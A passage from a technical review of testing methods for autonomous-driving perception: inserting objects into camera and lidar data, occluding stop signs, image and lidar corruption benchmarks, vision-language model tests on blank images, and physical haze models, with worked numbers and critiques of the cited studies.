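The scores in the last two rows start lower because they cover only the edited object. Yin and colleagues tried two strengths of each of these edits, and the table gives the lower score.

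The 23-point drop for material on Pascal VOC is by far the largest. Yin and colleagues conclude that all the models are more vulnerable to changes in material than to other changes in appearance, and suggest that the models rely heavily on texture. The COCO-Stuff results don't support such a general claim, because average scores there were lower after changes to the weather (37.5) and the artistic style (35.6) than after changes to the material. Some material edits may also make the original label incorrect, since a horse changed to stone could be considered a statue.

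The size and position results are harder to interpret because they lack the redrawing control. Part of the drop of about three points on Pascal VOC could come from the filled hole. Filtering may also have affected the scores, because the software excluded pixels on which a model trained on real images had an unusually high or low error. This removes badly drawn regions but can also remove genuine failures, so the effect of an edit may be larger than the benchmark shows.

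The type of model mattered more for changes in appearance than for changes in size or position. On Pascal VOC, older convolutional networks kept 81–86% of their score across all the appearance changes, including weather and style, while open-vocabulary models, which can segment classes named in a text prompt, kept 90–94%. When objects shrank or moved, every model kept 94–99%, so the larger training sets of the open-vocabulary models brought no clear advantage. A model can also keep a smaller share of its score and still perform better. On COCO-Stuff, the open-vocabulary model SEEM kept 90% of its score after size and position changes and the older DeepLabV3+ kept 94%, but SEEM scored higher on every edited set.

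Most of these edits have only one or two strengths, which makes it hard to find the point at which a model fails. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) changes texture gradually by blending the original image with a retextured version:

blended image = (1 − t) × original + t × retextured.

Here t rises from 0.05 to 1 in 20 steps, and a tester can record the step at which a detector stops detecting the object. However, the intermediate images are mixtures of two pictures rather than photographs of a real material.

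Changing an object's pose is more difficult. Rotating a cut-out van tilts it in the image, but showing it from the side requires surfaces that may not be visible in the original photograph. A generative model can fill them in, but the tester then needs a new label. A simulator with a 3D model of the van avoids both problems.

### Changing the background or replacing the object

Replacing the background keeps the object and changes its context, the reverse of object removal. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) examines a seal detector by erasing the seals, replacing them with boats, or pasting the original seals, with slightly blurred edges, onto a new background. If the detector still reports a seal after the erasure, it may be relying on the ice and water. If it labels the boat a seal, it may be responding to any compact shape in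 the right place. If it misses the seal on a new background, it depends on the old one. A tester could make the same edits to a pedestrian, using a litter bin as the replacement.

*ObjectCompose* (2024) used diffusion to change backgrounds while preserving the object, and found that convolutional networks were relatively more robust at classification than transformers, a newer type of network. Yin and colleagues found the opposite for segmentation under changes in appearance. These results don't contradict each other because they concern different tasks, but neither supports choosing a detector by its architecture alone.

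Large benchmarks of this kind need an automatic check that each edit worked, and the check can bias the results. For *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025), an inpainting model drew new objects into COCO images, and the detector YOLOv8x checked whether they were there. If it failed to find an object in three attempts, the image was dropped, which left 97,722 images. The dataset is therefore unsuitable for measuring how often YOLOv8x misses objects, and it probably makes similar detectors look better than they are. Checking with a different detector wouldn't necessarily be better. On 1,000 images that people had checked, Grounding DINO recognised only 39% of the successful edits, so it would have discarded most of the valid tests.

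## Adding objects to a scene

A tester can add an object instead of removing one. If the tester adds a second van to the street scene, the perception system's object list should include that van and still include the cyclist in the other lane. The tester adds the van to the sensor data, because adding it directly to the object list would test only the planner.

### Choosing, placing and blending an object

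The object can be a cut-out from another photograph or a 3D model. The tester looks for a plausible position. A van, for example, has to stand on the road, face a sensible direction and not overlap other vehicles. Its size must match its distance. An object twice as far away looks half as tall, so a van 120 pixels tall at 20 metres should be 60 pixels tall at 40 metres. Next, the tester adjusts the van's colour and brightness to the light in the scene. Finally, the van has to hide whatever is behind it, and anything in front has to hide the van.

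The tester should count inserted objects that the detector misses separately from original objects that it stops detecting. If the detector misses an inserted van, the van may look artificial. If it stops detecting a cyclist whose pixels were not edited, the cause must be either the van or an unnatural edge around it.

### An elephant in a living room

In the early study *The Elephant in the Room* (2018), Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos cut an elephant out of one COCO photograph and pasted it at many positions in a photograph of a living room, without regard to plausibility. The detector had been trained to recognise elephants, but it missed this one at many positions and labelled it a chair at another. The elephant also affected the detection of objects it didn't touch. The detector stopped detecting a cup and a book, and changed the label of a chair to couch.

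They then moved inserted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels and scored each result:

S = (total overlap of matched boxes) ÷ max(boxes after − 1, boxes before).

The "− 1" allows for the inserted object. If the detector found three objects before the insertion and misses one of them afterward, while the other two boxes stay the same, S is 2/3. The table gives the percentage of positions at which the score fell below each threshold.

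| Positions counted | S below 0.5 | S below 0.7 | S below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6 | 31.3 | 53.7 |
| New object covers at most 20% of any other | 6.7 | 8.2 | 22.6 |
| New object covers no other | 4.5 | 4.95 | 9 |

Occlusion explains most of the effect, but some of it remains when the new object covers nothing. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only 29 images, and the detectors date from 2018 or earlier.

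Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several ways an added object could affect a distant detection. Many detectors discard a box if it overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. If the added object hides another object, the hidden object's box disappears, and a neighbouring box that the detector had discarded may appear in its place, which can set off a chain of changes across the image. A detector also uses pixels outside an object's box. In one demonstration, the detector labelled a partly visible cat a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box made no difference, but blacking out the background inside the box as well corrected the label to "cat". Random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

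Adding an out-of-place object to a scene, such as an elephant to a living room, tests whether a detector can recognise the object from its own pixels, without help from the surroundings. When a detector finds a van at the kerb, the tester can't tell how much the kerb contributed. A detector needs to recognise objects out of context when, for example, a sofa falls off a lorry onto a motorway. These tests provide little information about how often a detector fails in service.

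Rosenfeld and colleagues also copied objects to new positions within the same image, to address the objection that a detector can't be expected to handle combinations it has never seen. Errors still occurred. For instance, the detector labelled the foot of a copied cow near a television as a remote control. The researchers acknowledge that the abrupt edges of pasted objects may have contributed to the failures.

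### Adding objects that belong in the scene

Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, tried to make the added objects plausible. Their tool, MetaOD, cuts objects out of photographs and discards the smallest 90% in each class, many of which are fragments or have low resolution. For each background image, it chooses a cut-out that resembles an object already there, resizes it to the average size of its class in that image, and pastes it where it covers no existing object.

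MetaOD ignores the detector's result for the inserted object, since poor blending could explain a miss. It compares the remaining boxes with the detector's output for the original image and reports a failure if they differ. In a preliminary experiment with eight detectors, inserting a bird close to an existing object caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions. Wang and Su therefore used nearby positions in their main test.

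That test covered the same eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It produced 38,345 failures from 292,206 images, or 13.1%. In one traffic scene, adding a vehicle caused a detector to stop detecting a cyclist and several cars.

The 13.1% overstates the failure rate because of how MetaOD creates extra images. When an insertion causes a failure, the tool moves the object towards the centre of the other objects and keeps the new image if the failure persists. This added 9,386 images, all of them failures. Without them, the rate is 28,959 out of 282,820, or 10.2%, and even that applies only to positions that Wang and Su expected to cause trouble.

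The evidence that the edited images look natural is weak. Wang and Su compared the edges in each edited image with those in its background and found about 98–99% agreement, whereas two random photographs agreed by less than 50%. But most of each image was unchanged, so agreement would probably be high even if a car had been pasted into the sky.

### The same car in camera and lidar data

Many vehicles combine a camera with lidar, so an inserted object has to appear in the data from both. If a tester pastes a car into the image alone, the laser beams still pass through the space it should occupy. This contradiction may help test how fusion software handles a faulty sensor, but it doesn't show how the system would respond to another car.

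*MultiTest* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) places a 3D car model in a virtual copy of the scene and generates both camera images and lidar data from it. A segmentation model identifies the lidar points on the road, and the software chooses a spot on the road where the car won't collide with anything. It then renders the car for a virtual camera and a virtual lidar with the same settings as the real sensors. A neural network adjusts the car's colour to match the photograph.

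The inserted car must also cast a shadow in the lidar data, because it blocks the laser from whatever is behind it. A car 1.8 metres wide and 15 metres ahead hides a stretch 1.8 × 40/15 = 4.8 metres wide on a wall 40 metres away. The software works out where each beam first hits the car, adds a point there, and deletes the old points in the shadow, which would otherwise make the car look transparent. It also removes a few of the new points at random and adds small errors to the positions of the rest, to imitate a real sensor's imperfect data.

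Gao and colleagues check that the camera and lidar data agree by projecting the inserted car's lidar box onto the image and calculating its intersection over union (IoU) with the car's image box. The IoU averaged 0.82. Copying cars from other recordings gave only about 0.30, because a photograph of a car can't be rotated to match its new direction. Combining MetaOD with a separate lidar tool gave 0.01.

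The oracle is the metamorphic relation for insertion. The software tries up to five positions for each insertion, adds at most three cars to a scene, and keeps an insertion only if it raises an error score. This score gives the most weight to missed objects, particularly those close to the vehicle. Gao and colleagues started from 200 scenes in KITTI, a driving dataset, and tested three fusion systems, one lidar detector and one camera detector. In the table, AP is in percentage points.

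| System | Sensors | Drop in AP, 3D boxes | Missed objects, 3D | Drop in AP, 2D boxes | Missed objects, 2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPNet | Both | 10.3 | 49 | 2.8 | 12 |
| FConv | Both | 32.3 | 178 | 24.3 | 96 |
| CLOCs | Both | 22.6 | 153 | 16.6 | 121 |
| Second | Lidar | 26.0 | 51 | – | – |
| CasRCNN | Camera | – | – | 30.1 | 90 |

Using two sensors didn't reliably protect a system. FConv, which had the largest 3D drop, uses detections from the image to choose which part of the point cloud to search. If the image detector misses a car, FConv may never properly search that car's lidar points. This may explain the drop, but testing one system of each design isn't enough to confirm it.

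These figures come from deliberately difficult scenes. When Gao and colleagues kept insertions regardless of the error score, the average 3D drop was 8.9 points instead of 22.8. The counts of missed objects also include both inserted cars and cars already in the scene, so some misses may be due to how the 3D models look.

### Vehicles that share lidar data

Some experimental systems let cars share sensor data by radio, so that one car can report a pedestrian hidden from another. An object inserted into a scene for these systems has to look right from every car's position. Guo and colleagues convert the object's location into each vehicle's coordinates, check that it lies on the road in every view, and simulate each vehicle's lidar separately. If the object is a car, one vehicle may receive points from its back and another from its side, while a third receives none because a lorry is in the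 way.

They tested six systems on scenes with inserted, deleted, moved, rotated and resized vehicles. In randomly chosen scenes, the systems failed on 17–28% of the objects that were at least partly hidden from the main vehicle, and on 13–27% of those more than 50 metres away. In scenes chosen because they were likely to reveal errors, these ranges rose to 31–45% and 25–38%. Many of the errors that data sharing is meant to prevent therefore remained, although insertion alone may not have caused them, since the tests mixed several kinds of edit. The tests measured only detection, not how the vehicle would have driven.

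### Objects that hide a stop sign

A tester can also add an object to block the view of something the system needs to find. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, did this in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*. In the CARLA driving simulator, a car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48 km/h) while ambulances, trees, bushes, poles or a pedestrian partly blocked the view. The researchers also altered the sign, for example with graffiti and optimised patches. The two sets of experiments covered 972 and 1,056 combinations of weather and obstruction.

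Five detectors processed the camera images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. Vassilev and colleagues averaged their confidence scores for the stop sign, counting any score below 0.20 as zero, and used the standard deviation to measure disagreement. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance:

stopping distance in metres = s × r/3.6 + s²/(250 × f).

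Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. With a one-second reaction and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car travels 13.4 metres before braking and 12.4 metres while braking, a total of about 25.8 metres. The experiments used 25.55 metres. Averaging makes the requirement strict, because if one detector misses the sign, the other four must average about 0.94.

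| Weather | Obstruction | Average score at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | None | Above 0.75 | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear | Ambulance | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Rain at night | Ambulance | About 0 | About 12.5 m |
| Heavy rain by day | Ambulance | About 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rain and fog at night | Ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Extreme rain, fog, low sun | Tree | About 0.70 | 19.55 m briefly, then about 8 m |

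In clear weather, the ambulance delayed recognition until the car was about one second from the sign. The car would have covered nearly all the remaining distance before it began to brake. Adding rain or fog delayed recognition by only another metre or two. But at 25.55 metres the ambulance had already reduced the score to about zero, so worse weather couldn't reduce it further. A smaller obstruction would be better for measuring how the two effects combine.

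Distance made both problems worse because a distant sign covers few pixels. Confidence didn't always rise steadily as the car approached. In the rain at night, average confidence reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres and then fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a drop could make a vehicle stop braking. Across all levels of obstruction, YOLOv8's confidence fell as the fog became denser, and its scores varied most when dense fog coincided with a low sun.

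The table shows cases that Vassilev and colleagues selected to illustrate failures, so it doesn't indicate how common they are. They also describe the obstruction as low, moderate or high rather than stating how much of the sign was visible at each distance. If the ambulance hid nearly all of the sign at 25 metres, a human driver might have missed it too. The test was too lenient in rain because it still used the dry-road stopping distance. The same formula gives about 51 metres for wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.25.

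Two runs with a real car showed similar problems when a person stood partly in front of a stop sign. At 10 mph, the average score passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered by 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of about 6 metres. At 25 mph, the score stayed near zero until the car was within its stopping distance of 19 metres. The standard deviation was small in the second run because all five detectors missed the sign. Two runs are too few to tell how much of the difference was due to speed.

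### Realism, control and the link with removal

The CARLA simulator let the NIST researchers change the weather while keeping the road, speed and sign the same, which is almost impossible on a real street. But its images aren't photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera produces sharp images at speeds where a real camera's would be blurred. Inserting an object into a recording preserves the real street, but gives the tester less control over the light and the rest of the traffic.

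Control over the added object matters more than realism when testing whether one object disturbs the detection of another. The tester can move the same object in small steps, and the object doesn't have to look natural if a comparison shows that its pasted edges don't cause the effect. For the comparison, the tester can paste a patch of background with the same outline at the same position. Realism is more important if the result is meant to support a claim about how the system performs in service.

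Requiring plausible positions can also bias the choice of scenes. When Gao and colleagues tried to add six cars, only 12–30% of the seeds produced a test, depending on the system, and busy city streets were particularly difficult. A test set built this way may contain too few crowded streets.

Adding a van to a scene can show whether it interferes with the detection of a pedestrian. A tester who only removes objects will miss such interference, because removal tests whether the detector relies on the van to find the pedestrian. Adding objects also avoids the main difficulty of removing them, which is inventing the background behind them.

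The tester can also check the two methods against each other by inserting a van into an empty stretch of road, removing it with the inpainting model, and comparing the detector's output on the result with its output on the original photograph. The original shows what the filled area should look like, so any difference between the outputs comes from the editing.

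## Adding noise, blur and lost data

Corruptions don't move the objects in the scene, so the tester can usually keep the original bounding boxes. Choosing the corruptions and their strength is harder, as is summarising the results without obscuring the worst ones.

### What a corruption does to a pixel or a lidar point

A digital image stores each pixel's brightness as numbers, usually one from 0 to 255 for each of three colours. The table shows how common corruptions change these numbers. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) names most of the causes.

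| Corruption | What happens to a pixel | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | It gains or loses a random amount drawn from a bell curve | Low light |
| Shot noise | It varies at random by an amount that depends on its brightness | Light arrives as separate photons |
| Impulse noise | A few scattered pixels become very bright or dark, and the rest stay the same | Bit errors |
| Defocus blur | It becomes the average of a disc of pixels around it | Lens out of focus |
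| Motion blur | It becomes the average of pixels along a line | Fast camera movement |
| JPEG compression | It changes slightly with its neighbours, because the format discards fine detail | Saving space |
| Contrast loss | It moves towards the average brightness of the image | Flat lighting |

Shot noise is largest relative to the signal in dark areas, because a photon count typically varies by about its square root. A pixel that receives an average of 100 photons varies by about 10%, while one that receives an average of 10,000 varies by about 1%.

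Blur does the most damage to narrow objects. If a pole three pixels wide has a brightness of 180 against a black background, averaging over nine horizontal pixels lowers its peak brightness to 180 × 3/9 = 60 and spreads it across eleven pixels. Contrast loss keeps every edge in place but makes it fainter. If it reduces all brightness differences to a quarter of their original size, a coat that was 40 levels darker than the road behind it becomes only 10 levels darker.

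Testers imitate measurement error by moving each lidar point a small random distance, weak echoes by deleting points at random, and a failed laser by deleting every point from one beam. A lost beam leaves a gap at one height. Beams 0.4 degrees apart are about 35 cm apart at a distance of 50 metres, so about five of them hit a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall. If every second laser fails, only two or three lines of points remain. Deleting half the points at random would thin all five lines, but the pedestrian's full height would still be visible.

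### ImageNet-C and its corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, an early benchmark whose design later work often follows. They applied 15 types of corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital effects, to ImageNet's validation images. Each type has five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of the validation set. Where possible, they also varied the corruption between images at the same severity, so each foggy image has its own fog pattern. They discouraged training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it hasn't seen.

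Some corruptions are harder than others, so they compared each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities).

A value of 100% means the model makes as many errors as AlexNet. The average of these values over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE).

A model can have a low corruption error simply because it is more accurate on clean images. Suppose blur raises AlexNet's error from 43.5% to an average of 80%, and a newer network's from 20% to 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%, even though its error rose by 40 points and AlexNet's by only 36.5. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. Here it is 40/36.5, or 110%. By this measure,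 they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet, a much more accurate network from 2015.

| Network | Error on clean images (%) | mCE (%) | Lowest corruption error (%) | Highest corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 97 (fog, brightness) | 134 (JPEG) |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 75 (brightness) | 107 (pixelation) |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 57 (brightness) | 89 (glass blur) |

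SqueezeNet is about as robust as AlexNet when measured by mean corruption error (mCE), but it makes a third more errors than AlexNet on JPEG-compressed images. This difference would matter a great deal in a vehicle that compresses its camera images.

These networks are a decade or more old, and their scores don't show how well current models perform. Newer scores are also hard to compare. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the ImageNet-C procedure. And if a developer doesn't disclose a model's training data, outsiders can't check whether that data includes the corruptions.

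Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which tests whether predictions stay stable under very small changes. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames, and in one type the image shifts sideways one pixel at a time. For such sequences, the flip probability is the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the predicted label changes. For example, 31 frames form 30 pairs, so three changes give a flip probability of 10%. The metamorphic relation here, that very small changes should not alter the prediction, is useful for driving because a detector that switches between "cyclist" and "pedestrian" makes tracking harder, even if it is right in most frames.

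### Relative performance and what an average hides

For object detectors, testers often report relative performance under corruption, which is the mean AP over all corruptions and severities divided by the AP on clean data. If a detector's AP falls from 40 to a mean of 20, its relative performance is 50%. A detector that falls from 50 to 22 scores 44%, although its AP is higher on both clean and corrupted images.

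Averaging over severities can also make very different detectors look the same:

| Detector | Clean AP | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| B | 40 | 38 | 36 | 24 | 2 | 0 | 20 | 50% |

Detector B is the better choice if the vehicle operates only in mild noise and stops when the noise gets worse, but it is much more dangerous if the vehicle keeps driving at severity 4. The mean gives all five severities equal weight, though they are rarely equally likely and equally important for a particular vehicle.

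### Thirty-two image perturbations for driving

Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, compared a much wider range of alterations. They searched 2,943 papers, found 38 types of alteration, and kept 32 after dropping those that could make an image invalid for driving, such as rotations that turn the road upside down. To set the severity levels, they strengthened each alteration until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five equal steps.

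SegFormer, a segmentation model, processed synthetic street images in an offline test. DAVE-2, a network that turns camera images directly into steering and throttle commands, drove in closed-loop tests in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Each simulator had its own trained DAVE-2, which drove ten roads at each of five severities, for 50 runs per alteration. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

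| Alteration | SegFormer: mean IoU | SegFormer: IoU at worst severity | Udacity: successful runs | Donkey Car: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 0.23 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 0.59 | 0.56 | 66% | 98% |
| Defocus blur | 0.57 | 0.47 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.29 | 54% | 90% |
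| Higher contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 | 90% | 52% |
| False colours | 0.50 | 0.34 | 24% | 82% |

SegFormer has almost the same mean IoU under fog and defocus blur, but at the worst severity it scores 0.29 under fog and 0.47 under blur. Its scores vary even more under Gaussian noise, from 0.64 at the mildest severity to 0.23 at the strongest.

The segmentation results were a poor guide to the driving results. Impulse noise was among the most damaging alterations for SegFormer and barely affected DAVE-2. Higher contrast had no visible effect on SegFormer but caused nearly half of the Donkey Car runs to fail. A developer therefore can't rank corruptions once and reuse the ranking for every system. This doesn't show that offline tests are useless, because SegFormer and DAVE-2 do different tasks.

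Results also differed between the simulators. False colours caused 38 of 50 runs to fail in Udacity and 9 in Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and colleagues think the simulators' different vehicle dynamics are the likely reason, but the networks were trained separately, which may also have contributed. Small differences between alterations mean little because a success rate of 86% over 50 runs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The runs also aren't fully independent, since they share ten roads.

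A success rate also gives little information about how the car drove. In Udacity, 86% of runs with Gaussian noise succeeded, but the average jitter in those runs, a measure of unsteady steering, rose from 2.8% to 44.8%. Of the 17 failures under JPEG compression, 16 were timeouts, whereas all 35 failures under simulated snow involved leaving the lane. Driving too slowly is much less dangerous than driving off the road, so the two kinds of failure should be counted separately.

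### Lidar errors within the sensor's specification

A lidar sensor makes small errors even when it works properly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) tested whether such errors affect detection. Most earlier work used larger changes. For example, the mildest noise in a benchmark they cite, by Sun and colleagues, moves points by 5 cm along one axis. Pham and colleagues moved points by at most 2 cm, the stated accuracy of the KITTI recordings they used.

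They ran five detectors, including the one from version 5.5 of Apollo, Baidu's automated driving system, on 3,769 KITTI frames. They also deleted one point in 10,000 and changed the number of points on each object to imitate darker or more reflective surfaces. The table shows the change in the number of detected objects as a percentage of the number found in the original data.

| Change to the point cloud | PointPillar | PointRCNN | Voxel RCNN | TED | Apollo |
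|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points moved by up to 2 cm | 9.6 | 17.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 6.5 |
| One point in 10,000 deleted | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| 60% of each object's points deleted | 20.8 | 23.5 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| 67% more points on each object | 4.0 | 13.2 | 5.2 | 1.8 | 4.1 |

The first row shows results for shifts drawn from a uniform distribution. With bell-shaped noise, the result for TED, the newest of the five detectors, changed by 3%. TED and Voxel RCNN detect only cars, and Pham and colleagues point out that larger objects are easier to detect despite small errors. The boxes often moved further than the points did. When points across the whole cloud were shifted, PointRCNN's boxes for 14–19% of objects moved by more than 10 cm, which is at least five times the largest shift in the input.

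Pham and colleagues claim that removing at most two points can noticeably reduce detection. They offer a plausible mechanism for Apollo, which adds up confidence over all the points in a region and discards the region if the total is too low, so one missing point can change the outcome. But the evidence is weaker than the claim. Three detectors' results didn't change at all. PointRCNN's results changed by 17 objects, but they also differ by four to seven when it processes identical data twice. Apollo's 2.5% change is larger, but a tester would need to compare it with Apollo's own variation between runs on unaltered data.

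Pham and colleagues then tested whether detection errors spread to trajectory prediction, which estimates where other road users will go. They measured how far Apollo's boxes had moved for objects within ten metres and added displacements of those sizes to the positions given to two predictors. Trajectron++, a research model, was mostly robust. When they displaced every third position, its predictions changed by less than 16 cm on average. In the worst 1% of cases, the error at the end of the predicted path could reach 2.5 times the displacement.

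Stale data did more harm. Replacing a single position with the one from the previous frame moved the predicted path by an average of 1.8 metres along one axis and 1.0 metre along the other. A repeated position makes a moving car appear to stop briefly and then jump forward. A car in the middle of its lane has about a metre of space on each side, so an error of this size can place it in the wrong lane.

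The results for Apollo's own predictor are harder to trust. Pham and colleagues tested it in one simulated scenario with one other vehicle, running the scenario 20 times for each displacement. Displacing the vehicle by 6 cm or less in every frame moved the end of its predicted path by almost 22 metres, while a displacement of several metres moved it by only 0.4 metres. This suggests that something other than the size of the error, perhaps timing in the simulator, affected the outcome. Pham and colleagues also note that Apollo updates its predictions and plans frequently, so a brief error need not lead to dangerous driving.

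### When a steady score means the model ignores the image

Some developers want to use vision-language models to explain or choose driving actions. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these models on DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions, such as whether a particular car is turning or going straight. It tested the models with clean images, with 15 types of corruption, including a failed camera and lost frames, and with completely black images.

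Most models seemed robust. On questions about the car's own steering and speed, corruption lowered GPT-4o's average score from 45.4 to 44.3, while people's fell from 69.5 to 54.1. The results on black images showed that this apparent robustness had a less favorable explanation. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions, where random guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Clean images (%) | Black images (%) |
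|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 59.5 |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5 | 58.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 | 54.5 | 17.5 |

GPT-4o kept 101% of its accuracy when given no images. The questions name a camera and the object's position in its image, and a model can use these details to guess what the object is doing. A model can also guess the most common answer. About 78.6% of the answers on the car's own behaviour were "going straight" in the dataset Xie and colleagues took their questions from, and *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) attributes high accuracy without images to this bias. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers, but LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" under every corruption.

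The models that lost the most accuracy may therefore be the ones that relied most on the image. Phi-3 scored 17.5%, well below chance, so it can't have been choosing answers at random. It may sometimes have declined to choose, which would be sensible with a black image. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the corruption in the question, several models became less accurate, partly because they replied that they couldn't tell. A plain accuracy score counts that reply as an error. A better score would separate refusals from wrong answers, because a vehicle can respond to a refusal by slowing down.

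The exact percentages matter less than the method, since newer models have replaced those tested. Xie and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly, which may have affected its scores. But the blank-image control is easy to run and belongs in any corruption test of a model that receives both text and images.

### Leaving out corruptions that overlap

Many corruptions are similar, so a tester can save time by grouping them and keeping one from each group. *Development of An Effective Corruption-Related Scenario-Based Testing Approach for Robustness Verification* (2023) finds the groups by training one detector on clean images and another for each corruption, then calculating an overlap score between 0 and 1 for every pair of corruptions. The score is high if training on either corruption also makes the detector more robust to the other.

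The tester chooses a threshold, such as 0.4, and the software proceeds as follows:

1. For each corruption, count how many others overlap with it by at least the threshold.
2. Keep the corruption with the highest count. If there is a tie, keep the one with the largest average overlap.
3. Remove the corruptions that it represents.
4. Repeat until no remaining pair reaches the threshold.

The study applied this to fog, rain, raindrops on the windscreen and six patterns of faulty pixels in simulated city and highway scenes. At a threshold of 0.4, three of the nine corruptions remained: fog, which also represented rain; faulty blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, which represented the other pixel faults; and raindrops. Stricter thresholds of 0.6 for the city and 0.5 for the highway also kept faulty columns of pixels.

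The full test set had 151,200 images for each type of road, made up of 5,400 clean images and 27 altered versions of each. The three representatives needed only ten altered versions, which cut the set by 61% to 59,400 images. The average precision on the smaller set was close to that on the full one when the study weighted each representative by the size of its group.

Finding the groups required training ten detectors, so the smaller set is worthwhile mainly for a team that will repeat the tests after many software updates. The groups can also change with the surroundings. Raindrops and faulty columns had an overlap of 0.38 on the highway and zero in the city. Even with a similar average, the smaller set may miss some failures, so it makes sense to run the full set before a release.

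The tester can use the time saved to examine the severities at which performance falls fastest. In the same study, performance in fog fell most steeply between 50 and 20 metres of visibility, so testing a few more distances in that range would locate the point of failure more precisely. Pairs of corruptions also need testing, because all the detectors did much worse when two corruptions occurred together, including those trained on each corruption separately.

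## Simulating weather and optical effects

Real fog fades a distant pedestrian much more than a near one, whereas lowering an image's contrast fades everything by the same factor. Simulating fog realistically therefore requires the distance to the surface shown at each pixel. Defocus also varies with distance, and lidar needs a separate model because it produces its own light.

### Haze and distance

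The usual haze model calculates the new brightness of each pixel from its brightness in clear air:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where t = exp(−b × d).

Here, I is the brightness in haze, J is the brightness in clear air, and d is the distance in metres from the camera to the surface. The transmission t is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera. The attenuation coefficient b, measured per metre, sets how dense the haze is. A is the airlight, the brightness of the haze itself, which comes from daylight that the droplets scatter towards the camera.

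Suppose a pedestrian in a coat of brightness 60 stands against a wall of brightness 100, the airlight is 200 and b is 0.03 per metre.

| Distance | t | Coat | Wall | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| 20 m | 0.55 | 123 | 145 | 22 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 169 | 178 | 9 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 193 | 195 | 2 |

The airlight adds the same amount to the coat and the wall, so the contrast between them depends only on t. If the tester used the value of t for 50 metres across the whole image, every pedestrian would keep 22% of their contrast, when the correct figure is 74% at 10 metres and 5% at 100 metres. The test might then underestimate how well the detector finds nearby people in real fog and overestimate how well it finds distant ones.

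In this model, b also determines visibility, which weather stations measure. Visibility in fog is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. This is about 3/b, so a value of 0.03 means a visibility of 100 metres. In the simulated fog of the corruption-grouping study, detection fell most steeply as visibility dropped from 50 to 20 metres, which corresponds to b rising from 0.06 to 0.15.

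Stereo cameras can supply the distances. The two cameras record the same object at slightly different positions, and the shift is smaller for distant objects. A shift of 25 pixels at 20 metres shrinks to 5 pixels at 100 metres, where an error of one pixel changes the estimated distance by about 20 metres. Errors along outlines can be more visible. If the software gives a pedestrian's arm the distance of the wall far behind her, the arm fades into the haze while the rest of her stays clear.

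The model assumes daylight and evenly spread haze. It doesn't include the light that headlights scatter off fog in front of the car at night. It also applies to linear light intensity, but most image files store brightness on a nonlinear scale, so an accurate simulation first converts the pixel values to linear intensity.

### Defocus and glare

A lens brings only one distance into perfect focus. It spreads a point at any other distance into a disc whose width is roughly

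k × |1/s − 1/d|,

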